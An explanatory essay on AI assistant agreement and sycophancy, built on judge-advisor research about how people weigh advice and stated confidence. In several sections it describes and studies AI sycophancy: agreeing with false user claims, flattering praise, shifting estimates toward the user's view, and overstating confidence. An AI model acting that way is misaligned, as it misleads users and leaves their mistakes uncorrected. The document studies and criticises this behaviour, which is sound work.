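# How much an AI assistant should agree with its user, given how people use advice

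## What agreement, advice and joint accuracy mean

People often already have an opinion when they bring a question to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Suppose a user writes that cooked rice left on the counter overnight should be safe after thorough reheating, and asks whether that is right. The assistant can agree, hedge or disagree. It should disagree here, because bacteria that grow in warm rice can leave behind a toxin that survives reheating. The user then decides how much weight to give the reply, if any, and whether to eat the rice.

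How much an assistant should agree with its users depends partly on how people use advice. When a user is wrong, an assistant that agrees too readily leaves the mistake uncorrected, but a correct reply does no good if the user ignores it. Much of the vocabulary comes from psychologists, who were studying how people take advice from one another long before chatbots existed.

### The judge-advisor experiment

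Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, define advice broadly, as any opinion or information that one person shares with another about a specific decision. Of the 143 articles they reviewed, about 82% used laboratory experiments, and the typical experiment follows a plan that researchers usually credit to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). It goes like this:

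1. A participant, the "judge", answers a question alone.
2. The experimenter shows the judge somebody else's answer. That somebody is the "advisor".
3. The judge answers again, and this final answer is the one that counts, often with a payment for accuracy.

The design is useful because it records the judge's first answer, which shows whether a judge who ended up close to the advisor moved there or started there.

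When the answers are numbers, researchers summarise the movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A judge who first answers 100, receives advice of 160 and settles on 122 has moved 22 of the 60 units toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.37. A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means that the judge adopted it fully. Average weights are usually below 0.5. The weight is negative if the judge moves away from the advice and above 1 if the judge overshoots it. When the advice equals the first answer, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, which is a problem for studying agreement.

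Experimenters using two-choice questions can get round this by also asking participants how confident they are. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) flashed two boxes of dots on a screen for 160 milliseconds and asked which box held more. Participants marked their answer and their confidence on a single scale. A virtual advisor then agreed or disagreed, and participants marked the scale again. The change in confidence measured the advisor's influence, so agreement could also have a measurable effect, for instance by raising someone's confidence from 70% to 85%.

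Experiments of this kind simplify what happens with an assistant. Kämmer and colleagues point out that participants mostly have no say in whether they get advice, they do not know the advisor, and they decide within minutes. The user with the rice chose to ask, may have used the same assistant for a year, and can argue back. The user also told the assistant the answer they had in mind before it replied, which makes sycophancy possible. In a typical experiment, the advice comes from a stranger who answered separately.

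### Accuracy does not fix agreement

Whether reheating makes the rice safe is a yes/no question. Over a long run of such questions, six quantities describe what goes on between a user and an assistant:

- p, the user's accuracy: how often the user's first answer is right.
- q, the assistant's accuracy: how often the assistant's answer is right.
- a, agreement when right: how often the assistant agrees on questions where the user's first answer is right.
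- b, agreement when wrong: how often it agrees on questions where the user's first answer is wrong.
- A, the agreement rate over all questions.
- J, joint accuracy: how often the user's final decision, made after the advice, is right.

With only two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with a wrong answer must hold the right one. That gives two equations:

A = pa + (1 − p)b

q = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

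The first term is the same in both. The second terms move in opposite directions, because each wrong answer the assistant agrees with raises its agreement rate and lowers its accuracy. An assistant can offset that loss of accuracy by agreeing more often when the user is right, so the same accuracy is possible at many different agreement rates.

Pescetelli and Yeung used this to build virtual advisors for an experiment on trust, in which participants were right about 70% of the time. The table shows two of those advisors as counts per 100 questions. The third row shows an advisor who answers without regard to what the user thinks.

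| Advisor | Both right | Only user right | Only advisor right | Both wrong | Advisor's accuracy (q) | Agreement (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 65 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 80% | 80% |
| Low agreement | 55 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 80% | 60% |
| Independent | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 80% | 62% |

The high-agreement advisor has a = 0.93 and b = 0.50, so it agrees with nearly all of the user's right answers and half of the wrong ones. The low-agreement advisor has a = 0.79 and b = 0.17. Both are right 80% of the time. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the equations allow an even wider range of agreement rates, from 50%, where the advisor disagrees with every wrong answer, to 90%, where it agrees with every right one.

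### How often an independent advisor agrees

An advisor who judges independently is as likely to be right when the user is wrong as when the user is right, so a = q and b = 1 − q. Its agreement rate is then

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. For p = 0.7 and q = 0.8 it comes to 0.56 + 0.06, or 62%. This is lower than many people would guess. An assistant that is clearly better than its user, and takes no notice of what the user wants to hear, will contradict that user on 38 questions out of 100. On 24 of those the assistant is right and on 14 the user is. The low-agreement advisor in the table, who might strike a user as contrary, is close to what plain independence produces.

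*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that pairs of judges, such as image classifiers, should agree more often when they are more accurate. The effect can be weak, however. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) derives the same relation in terms of disagreement and shows that its slope is 2p − 1, where p is the user's accuracy. At p = 0.7 the slope is 0.4, so making the assistant ten points more accurate raises agreement by only four points. A 60%-accurate assistant would agree with this user 54% of the time and a 90%-accurate one 66%. If the user is guessing (p = 0.5), the slope is zero and every independent assistant agrees with the user on half the questions, however accurate it is. Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that a judge who takes an independent advisor's agreement rate as an estimate of its accuracy will underestimate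 the advisor, unless the judge is never wrong.

Real pairs of humans and machines agree somewhat more than independence predicts. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, deepfakes, news headlines and other items, with and without AI advice. The AI was right in 77% of cases. Human and AI disagreed in about a third of cases, with the AI right in 21% of all cases and the human right in 13%. The unaided humans were therefore right about 69% of the time, and a and b were roughly 0.81 and 0.32. If the judgments had been independent, a would have been 0.77 and b 0.23, and the agreement rate would have been near 60% instead of about 66%. The difference probably arises because some cases are hard for everybody, and pooling easy datasets with hard ones increases it further. Nothing here suggests flattery, since the AI's answers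 are compared with first judgments that people made without it. An agreement rate above the independent one is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is trying to please.

### What the user ends up deciding

Joint accuracy, J, depends on the user as well as the assistant. It seems a fair approximation that users keep their answer whenever the assistant agrees. If they also keep it whenever the assistant disagrees, the advice changes nothing and J equals the user's own accuracy, p, which is 70% in the running example. If they always switch to the assistant's answer when it disagrees, J equals the assistant's accuracy, q, which is 80%.

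Users who could tell exactly which disagreements to accept would be right more often than either they or the advisor would be alone. They would be wrong only where both they and the advisor were initially wrong, so J would reach 1 − (1 − p)b. That ceiling is 85% with the high-agreement advisor and 95% with the low-agreement advisor. The two advisors are equally accurate, but the ceiling is ten points lower with the first because it confirms three times as many of the user's mistakes. Real users may not reach these ceilings, since Berger and colleagues conclude that people do not separate correct from incorrect AI advice well enough.

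### Warranted agreement and sycophancy

An assistant should often agree with a user who is right 70% of the time. Agreement is a problem when it is sycophantic. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that an assistant gives because it pleases the user, not because the evidence supports it. This definition does not require a motive. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, since nobody can observe a model's intentions directly. In practice, researchers test whether the assistant would have answered differently if the user had not stated a view.

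In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) describe a user who says they believe 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model calls the user brilliant and answers 5. The paper counts this as sycophantic agreement only if the model answers the same question correctly when the user offers no opinion. Otherwise, the model may be bad at subtraction. Similarly, an independent assistant with 80% accuracy agrees with one wrong answer in five by mistake, so b = 0.2 alone is not evidence of sycophancy. A rise in b when the assistant can see the user's answer, on the same questions and with no new evidence, does suggest sycophancy.

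Definitions differ on whether the truth of the user's claim should matter. Vennemeyer and colleagues call agreement genuine if the claim was correct. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) define the fault as giving a user's assertion more weight than the evidence available at the time supports. On their view, an assistant that accepts a false claim on credible evidence has done nothing wrong, while one that drops a well-supported answer merely because the user insists has made a mistake, even if the user later turns out to be right. Their definition seems better, because an assistant cannot act on information it does not have. However, most experiments count cases of agreement, which is easier with the outcome-based definition.

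In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a wish for reassurance; the reply shifts toward that cue; and the shift weakens the reply's factual grounding, its correction of the user or its coverage of alternatives. By this test, an assistant that commiserates about the wasted rice and says to throw it out is not sycophantic. An assistant that gives the microwave time the user asked for, without mentioning that the rice sat on the counter overnight, is sycophantic even though it never said "you're right".

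### Claims, actions and tone

In the rice example, an assistant could accept the user's claim (reheating makes the rice safe), support a possible action (serving it to guests), or be agreeable in how it talks to the user. It can do one of these without another. For example, it could grant that the rice probably won't hurt anyone and still advise against serving it, or it could reject the claim kindly.

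Research papers use "sycophancy" for many different behaviours. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that measured agreement with false claims, endorsement of what users did in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question how they framed a situation. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable claims and only one with implicit deference to a user's abilities or status. They also asked 106 researchers to rate specific behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and deferential language only 0.21, and individual raters differed widely. The choice of measure can reverse a result. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether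 models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of social validation.

Praise is separate from agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes adopting a user's position from rating the position, or the person, too highly, and finds that most excessive praise goes to the user's work. For example, an assistant can overrate an essay without agreeing with its claims. When Vennemeyer and colleagues altered a model's internal activations so that it praised users more, its rate of agreement hardly changed. Experiments can easily separate warmth from agreement too. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their agreeing, neutral and challenging assistants identical instructions on tone and varied only how each responded to the user's views. The quantities a, b and A describe agreement with claims, so a study that varies warmth or praise does not determine them.

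### Where accuracy applies

p, q and J presuppose a right answer that somebody can eventually check. Dot counts have one, and so do diagnoses that a later test confirms and forecasts once the event has happened. The question of whether tea or coffee is better has no such answer. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) put opposite opinions on a range of topics to a language model prompted to act as a casual friend. The model agreed with one side of the tea-or-coffee question 100% of the time and with the other side 95% of the time, and the results for cats against dogs were the same. It always agreed with one stance on the shape of the earth and never with the opposite stance. Agreeing with both sides about tea or coffee may well be sycophancy, but it left no user with a false belief about tea, and joint accuracy is undefined for that question.

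Accuracy is harder to define for moral and personal disputes. Some benchmarks score the assistant against the judgment of a crowd, which measures agreement with the crowd, not accuracy in the sense used for dots or diagnoses. Many decisions combine factual questions with moral or personal ones. Whether to leave a job, for example, depends on how much the user minds the commute and on what the contract says about notice, which an assistant can get right or wrong.

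## How far people move toward advice

The judge in the earlier numerical example gave the advice a weight of 0.37, which is close to what people give on average. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 measurements from 129 independent datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39.

How far participants moved toward advice depended most on what they believed about the advisor. They moved 32% of the way when the advisor's description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested good advice, as with experts. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as forecasts and ratings.

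The true averages may be somewhat lower. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies in which people gave advice little weight are missing from the literature, and researchers usually count a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) points out that most of the evidence comes from students with little at stake, although paying participants for accuracy had no independent effect in the pooled data. The experiments resemble the use of an AI assistant in one respect, since the advice arrived through a computer in 111 of the 129 datasets.

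When two people are equally good at answering a question, each should usually move about halfway toward the other's answer. Most people move less than that. Psychologists call this discounting, which means giving advice less weight than would make the final answer most accurate.

### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

People often keep their first answer exactly, and sometimes they adopt the advisor's number exactly, so an average weight of 0.37 does not mean that people always move a bit over a third of the way toward the advice. Himmelstein's (2022) dual-hurdle model therefore splits the decision into two stages. The judge first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only a judge who compromises then decides how far to move. Himmelstein reanalysed three earlier sets of studies, one of them on advice from algorithms, and in each set the weights clustered in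 three places.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied a model of this kind to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. People most often compromised between their own judgment and the advice, and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. But the studies differed a lot, and in some, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

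An average can mislead. If a judge ignores the advice in 40 of 100 answers, goes exactly halfway in 46 and adopts it in 14, the average weight is 0.37, but no single answer has a weight near that. Getting users to adopt an assistant's correct answers might therefore involve two separate problems, since some users never consider moving and others move too little. Discounting is also more harmful with this split than it would be if every answer had the average weight, as the arithmetic below shows.

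### Near and far advice

The weight people give advice also depends on how far it lies from their first answer. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which students estimated quantities such as the distance between two European capitals or the calories in a food. In most of them, a computer produced the "advice" by raising or lowering each student's first answer by a set percentage, from 5% to as much as 150%.

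Students mostly ignored advice that was very close to their own answer, and in the first experiment they kept that answer about 80% of the time when the advice was nearest. The weight they gave the advice then rose steeply with distance, peaked when the advice was about 64% away from their first answer, and fell gradually after that. The rise is much better established than the fall. It appeared in all six experiments, whereas the fall was statistically significant in only three, and not when Schultze and colleagues pooled the data.

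Earlier work had found only that people give advice less weight as it gets further from their first answer. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked students for the dates of historical events and gave them advice that was at a near, intermediate or far distance from their answers. Among students who knew the subject better than most, the weight dropped from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice. Students who knew less gave far advice about as much weight as near advice, perhaps because they took a big gap as a sign that they were wrong. Schultze and colleagues argue that three categories of distance were too coarse to show what happens very close to the first answer.

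In the six experiments, people moved further as the advice got further from their own answer, even where they gave it less weight. The same was true of Yaniv's better-informed students. Multiplying their average weights by the average distances gives shifts of roughly 8, 14 and 16 years as the advice got further away. On this evidence, an assistant whose answer is very different from the user's would not move the user further by offering one closer to the user's.

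People lose little accuracy by ignoring advice close to their own estimate. Someone who estimates 1,000 km and ignores advice of 1,050 km would have changed their answer by at most 50 km had they followed it. Schultze and colleagues found that such advice still made people more confident in the answer they kept.

### What discounting costs

The case for moving halfway rests on what Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call bracketing. Two answers bracket the truth when one is too high and the other too low. Suppose a distance is 1,000 km, the user says 900 and the advisor says 1,060. Their errors are 100 and 60, but the average of their answers, 980, is off by only 20. If both are too high, at 1,040 and 1,100, the average is off by 70, which is also the expected error of picking one of the two at random. Averaging is therefore never less accurate than a random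 pick would be on average, and it is sometimes much more accurate. Many participants in Larrick and Soll's experiments wrongly thought that the average of two judges' answers would be no more accurate than the average judge.

When one judge is better than the other, halfway is no longer the best place to stop. Write w for the weight of advice. Suppose that neither the user nor the advisor tends to be too high or too low overall, and that their errors are independent. The average squared error of the final answer is then

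(1 − w)² × var(user) + w² × var(advisor)

where var(user) and var(advisor) are the average squared errors of the user and the advisor alone. Increasing w shrinks the user's contribution to the error and enlarges the advisor's. The total is smallest when

w = var(user) / (var(user) + var(advisor))

The table gives the error that remains at different weights, as a fraction of the error the user would have made alone.

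| Weight of advice | Advisor as accurate as the user | Advisor's error variance one ninth of the user's | Advisor's error variance four times the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 3.25 |
| 1 (adopt) | 1.00 | 0.11 | 4.00 |

When the advisor is as accurate as the user, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5, which halves the user's squared error. A weight of 0.37 reduces the error to 0.534 of its original value, which is only slightly worse. So users lose little accuracy by discounting a peer's advice, provided they give it some weight.

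Discounting the advice of someone much better leaves the user with more error than necessary. If the advisor's typical error is a third of the user's, the advisor's error variance is one ninth of the user's, and the best weight on the advice is 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the user's original squared error. A weight of 0.37 leaves 0.41 of it, about four times as much. Even a weight of 0.48, which people give to advisors who sound good, leaves 0.30. This matters for AI assistants because they are considerably more accurate than the user on many questions.

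Picking one answer can also be better than averaging. If the errors are independent, a user does better to adopt the advisor's answer than to go halfway when the advisor's error variance is less than a third of the user's. But it is hard to know when that is true. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, describe a model by Soll and Larrick that compares averaging with picking the judge who seems better. Averaging does better in most situations, but the result depends on how much the two judges differ in ability, how likely the user is to notice which is better, and how much their information overlaps.

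Yaniv's data support the claim that people lose little accuracy by discounting a peer's advice. In his first study, 30 students estimated dates and then saw the estimates of other students, who were about as accurate. They gave this advice an average weight of 0.27. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Yet the advice had already cut the average error from 56.2 to 44.8 years, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3–6%.

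These calculations assume that a person uses much the same weight each time. If the weights vary in a way unrelated to who is right, the squared error with an equally accurate advisor rises by twice the variance of the weights. For the 100 imaginary answers above, the error rises from 0.53 to 0.77, which removes about half the benefit of the advice even though the average weight is still 0.37. Real people probably lose less, because they can somewhat tell good advice from bad. In another of Yaniv's studies, students gave a weight of about 0.34 to advice that pointed toward the truth and 0.28 to advice that pointed away from it. That difference is small, and it would not make up for the loss when someone either fully adopts or fully rejects each piece of advice.

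### When both make the same mistakes

Users and advisors often share information, so their errors are rarely independent. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models the correlation between judges and finds that it depends heavily on the correlation between the cues they use. For instance, a user and an assistant that have absorbed the same popular misconception will tend to make the same mistake.

If the errors have a correlation r, the squared error of the final answer gains an extra term:

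2w(1 − w) × r × sd(user) × sd(advisor)

where sd is the square root of the error variance, or roughly the size of a typical error. For equally accurate judges the best weight is still 0.5, but there is less to gain. At r = 0.5, going halfway leaves 0.75 of the user's squared error and a weight of 0.37 leaves 0.77, so discounting hardly matters.

Correlated errors make it less harmful to discount a peer's advice but more harmful to discount an expert's. Suppose the advisor's typical error is a third of the user's and the correlation between their errors, r, is also one third. The correlation raises the best weight on the advice from 0.9 to 1, because averaging in the user's own answer would no longer improve on the advisor's. Adopting the advice completely leaves 0.11 of the user's squared error, while a weight of 0.37 leaves 0.46.

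An advisor who starts from the user's answer creates a more damaging correlation. In Yaniv's third study, a computer took each student's own first estimate, added or subtracted between 15 and 75 years, and presented the result as another person's opinion. Half of these shifts pointed toward the truth and half away from it. The students still gave this advice weights between 0.23 and 0.38, depending on how far it was from their estimate and how much they knew. Their average error fell only from 65.6 to 63.4 years, whereas genuine advice had reduced it by about 20% in his other studies. A sycophantic assistant does something similar if it shifts its own estimate toward the user's. The user then gives weight to what looks like a second opinion, although much of it is their own first opinion with some noise added.

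### Why people discount

Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the advisor's. Someone who remembers that the Suez Canal opened some time before a particular war has a reason to keep their own date, but is given no reason for the advisor's "1830". People who know more should therefore discount advice more, because they can recall more support for their own view. In his first study, the better-informed half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the rest. He thinks this explanation fits better than vanity or a wish to seem consistent, since the students answered in private, were paid for accuracy and didn't have to justify their answers.

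*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* poses a difficulty for this account. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they had received the same feedback about past accuracy in both situations. The paper concluded that neither access to reasons nor another common explanation, that people simply believe they are better than others, adequately explains why people give their own estimates too much weight.

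A person's first answer may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. This would explain why merely having an answer of one's own affects how far people move toward advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, call a person's own opinion a main obstacle to using other people's opinions well, and suggest that people might do better to suspend judgment until they have heard them. But anchoring does not explain everything, because it predicts many small adjustments, and Himmelstein found that people often make no adjustment at all and sometimes adopt the advice completely.

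People may also be cautious because some advisors mislead. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery accepts that participants in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice. But he suggests that they bring a default caution that evolved, genetically or culturally, in a world where trusting too easily can go badly wrong.

He tested part of this with a small experiment on historical dates. Participants received advice from two advisors, and the same random process generated the advice for both. He told participants that one advisor would always give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to steer them away from the right answer. The 17 participants in the analysis rated each piece of advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive. They gave advice they rated as honest an average weight of 0.67 if it came from the "always honest" advisor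 and 0.48 if it came from the other one. An earlier study with the same design had produced the same result. So suspicion of an advisor lowers the weight people give even to advice they take to be sincere.

### Is discounting reasonable?

The best argument for discounting advice comes from the table above. A weight of 0.37 improves on the user's own answer as long as the advisor's error variance is less than about 4.4 times the user's. For a weight of 0.5 the limit is 3 times, and for 0.9 it is only 1.2 times. A weight of 0.37 therefore seems a sensible default for advice from strangers, who might be incompetent or dishonest, because it gives the user most of the benefit of a good peer and does little harm if the advisor is fairly bad.

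The default would be fully rational only if people dropped it once they had evidence that the advisor was good, and they only partly do. Yaniv's first study allows a rough check, using average errors in place of standard deviations and treating the errors as independent. The better-informed students had an average error of 46 years and their advisors 50, so the best weight for them to give the advice was about 0.47. They gave it 0.20. The less-informed students had an average error of 66 years, so their best weight was about 0.64, and they gave the advice 0.33. The less-informed students were right to give the advice more weight, but both groups gave it only about half the weight they should have.

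Participants in Jaquiery's study also gave advice less weight than was best for accuracy. Their first answers were off by 19 years on average and the advice by 8, which implies a best weight of about 0.85. They gave a weight of 0.67 to advice from an advisor they had been told was always honest, even counting only the advice they believed. But they may reasonably have doubted how much the advisor knew, since an honest advisor can still be wrong and they got no feedback on their answers in that part of the experiment.

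Bailey and colleagues' averages show the same weak response across the field. People give advice only 16 points more weight when the advisor sounds good than when the advisor sounds bad. By the formula, the weight should rise by 60 points, from 0.2 to 0.8, when the advisor's typical error falls from twice the user's to half of it. Experiments describe advisors more vaguely than that, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people trust poor advisors slightly too much and good ones much too little. Discounting advice looks like a decent rule of thumb, but people seem to adjust it too little for the advisor's quality, which hurts them most when the advisor is far better than they are.

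### Does it hold for advice from AI?

The two-stage pattern appeared in research on AI advice before chatbots were common. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) recruited over 1,100 online workers for tasks such as identifying the period of a painting or deciding whether a comment was sarcastic. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw advice, and answered again. The advice was labeled as coming from an AI for some participants and from people for others, but it was otherwise the same, and all were told it was 80% accurate.

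Labeling advice as "AI" or "human" changed how often people moved their answers, which Vodrahalli and colleagues call activation. On the paintings, people moved 52% of the time after "AI" advice and 46% after "human" advice. On sarcasm the order reversed, with 34% for AI and 40% for humans. These differences matched participants' beliefs about whether AI or humans would be better at each task. When people did change their answers, the researchers found no significant difference between the two labels in how far they moved. In a follow-up, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion, with advice from a real AI model. They moved their answers 29.7% of the time when they thought the advice came from an AI and 29.8% when they thought it came from a person.

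So people seemed to decide whether the source was worth listening to on that task, and then to weigh a machine's advice much as they would a person's. The tasks were choices between two labels, so moving the slider might only mean that someone became more or less sure of the same label. How often users switch answers in yes/no tasks matters more for joint accuracy, and needs separate measurement.

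Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) give more recent figures for numerical advice in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*. In their study, 69 participants played a city manager who forecasts things like the number of applications to a grant programme. After making a first forecast, participants saw a recommendation attributed to their organisation's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Liu and Sinchaisri measured the weight participants gave the recommendation in two ways: by fitting a single weight to all the forecasts together, and by calculating a weight for each forecast and then averaging across participants.

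| Source of the advice | Single fitted weight | Average across participants |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks first by one measure and last by the other, but the ranking means little because the uncertainty ranges for the fitted weights overlap widely and each source appeared with different forecasting tasks. The fitted weights are higher than the averages across participants. Because they count forecasts more heavily when the advice was far from the participant's first answer, this difference suggests that people gave such distant advice more weight, which fits the steep rise that Schultze and colleagues found. The averages across participants, 0.38 to 0.44, are in the same range as the weights people give to human advisors.

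When participants saw both AI recommendations at once, they gave fitted weights of 0.35 to their own forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI's and 0.28 to the personal AI's. The two AIs together got about two thirds of the weight, which would be close to ideal if all three forecasts were equally accurate and independent. But two real AI systems might well share errors, in which case the second should count for less.

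The experiment used numbers fixed in advance, not output from a live AI system. Participants also learned the correct outcome after each of these rounds, which users of an assistant rarely do, and could not ask for an explanation. An assistant that can argue for its advice in conversation may influence people more. Still, the difference between the two columns matters in practice. If an assistant's typical error is a third of the user's, a weight of 0.40 on its advice leaves 0.38 of the user's squared error, a weight of 0.65 leaves 0.17, and the best possible weight leaves 0.10.

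## How an advisor's stated confidence changes the weight of its advice

In most of the experiments so far, participants saw the advisor's answer but not how sure the advisor was. An AI assistant usually indicates how sure it is. It might tell the user with the rice that the toxin "definitely" survives reheating or that it "may" survive, and the user has to decide how much that choice of word should matter.

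### The confidence heuristic

People tend to take confidence as a sign of accuracy. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. A calibrated advisor's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so its 80% answers are right 80% of the time. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, partly because they thought this advisor knew more and had been right more often. Price and Stone call this assumption the confidence heuristic.

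As Pescetelli and Yeung point out, the heuristic of giving confident advice more weight is justified to the extent that confidence predicts accuracy. It misleads listeners if an advisor always sounds too sure, and it helps little if the advisor is equally sure of everything. An advisor who is right 80% of the time and says "80%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but listeners can't tell which answers are right. To help them do so, the advisor must be more confident when right than when wrong, which researchers call discrimination.

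Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, note that people use the confidence heuristic despite evidence that confidence and accuracy are barely related, and even when advisors inflate their confidence to gain influence. The relation may be stronger than that in general, since Pescetelli and Yeung cite studies in which confidence does track accuracy. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively see moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation allows a lot of certainty.

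### Advisors who know when they are right

Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment separated an advisor's accuracy from the value of its confidence. The 46 participants did the dot-counting task with four virtual advisors, each of which began half its answers with "I'm sure" and half with "I think". The advisors differed in how often they were right and in whether those phrases meant anything:

| Advisor | Right overall | Right after "I'm sure" | Right after "I think" |
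|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, calibrated | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Accurate, uncalibrated | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, calibrated | 60% | 100% | 20% |
| Inaccurate, uncalibrated | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Advice influenced participants more when the advisor sounded confident. Stated confidence accounted for about 12% of the variation in influence, compared with 2% for accuracy and 1% for calibration. But sounding confident increased the influence of calibrated advisors more than that of uncalibrated ones, so participants did not rely on stated confidence alone.

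Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. When Pescetelli and Yeung analysed the groups separately, the extra influence of a calibrated advisor's confidence was statistically significant only in the group with feedback. The difference between the groups was not itself significant, but with 23 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It is therefore unclear how well people can learn whose confidence to believe when they get no feedback.

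The table also shows how much good confidence signals help. A user who is right 70% of the time and equally sure of every answer does best with the accurate but uncalibrated advisor by always following its advice, which gives a joint accuracy of 80%. With either calibrated advisor, the same user can follow the "I'm sure" answers, ignore the rest, and be right 85% of the time. An advisor that is right only 60% of the time is therefore more useful to this user than one that is right 80% of the time, if its stated confidence shows which answers to follow. The user could even reach 90% with the inaccurate, calibrated advisor by also reversing its "I think" answers, though few people would think to try that.

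### When a confident advisor turns out to be wrong

Confidence can also make an advisor less credible if the advisor makes a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested this in two experiments on courtroom testimony (*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, 2007), which Jarrett describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In the first, 48 students read a transcript in which the key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some uncertainty. Students believed the sure witness more. But in half of the transcripts, the witness mistakenly claimed that a thief had left a room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students who read those versions believed the sure witness less than the unsure one.

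In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first, the participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the participants found the other witness more credible. Both witnesses had made the same sort of mistake, so the confident one lost credibility for having been sure of it.

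MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy by default, but override that default when they learn how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy. This should discourage an advisor from bluffing, but only if its mistakes come to light. A user who eats the reheated rice and feels fine has learned little about whether the advice was right, because unsafe rice often does no harm.

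### Adding two opinions together

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone has looked into it. The user is 70% sure of A, and the assistant is 80% sure of B. If both are calibrated and their errors are independent, the exact way to combine their opinions is to convert each probability into odds for A, take the logarithms, and add them.

log odds of B = log(0.3 / 0.7) + log(0.8 / 0.2) = −0.85 + 1.39 = 0.54

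Log odds of 0.54 correspond to odds of 1.71 to 1, or a probability of 63%. The user should therefore switch to B, but without much conviction. Counting cases in the running example gives the same probability, since the assistant is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements.

For a yes/no choice, the rule amounts to going with whoever is more confident. This version of the confidence heuristic works only if both the user and the assistant are honest about how confident they are. The assistant must also ignore the user's opinion when it arrives at its 80%, since the user would otherwise count that opinion twice.

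Suppose the assistant has good reason to be 80% confident but says either "95%" or "I might be wrong". "I might be wrong" has no fixed meaning, so assume the user takes it to mean 60%. The table shows how confident the user ends up being in B. The "80%" column also shows the true chance that B is right.

| User's initial confidence in A | Assistant says "80%" | Assistant says "95%" | Assistant says "I might be wrong" |
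|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 94% | 55% |
| 70% | 63% | 89% | 39% |
| 90% | 31% | 68% | 14% |

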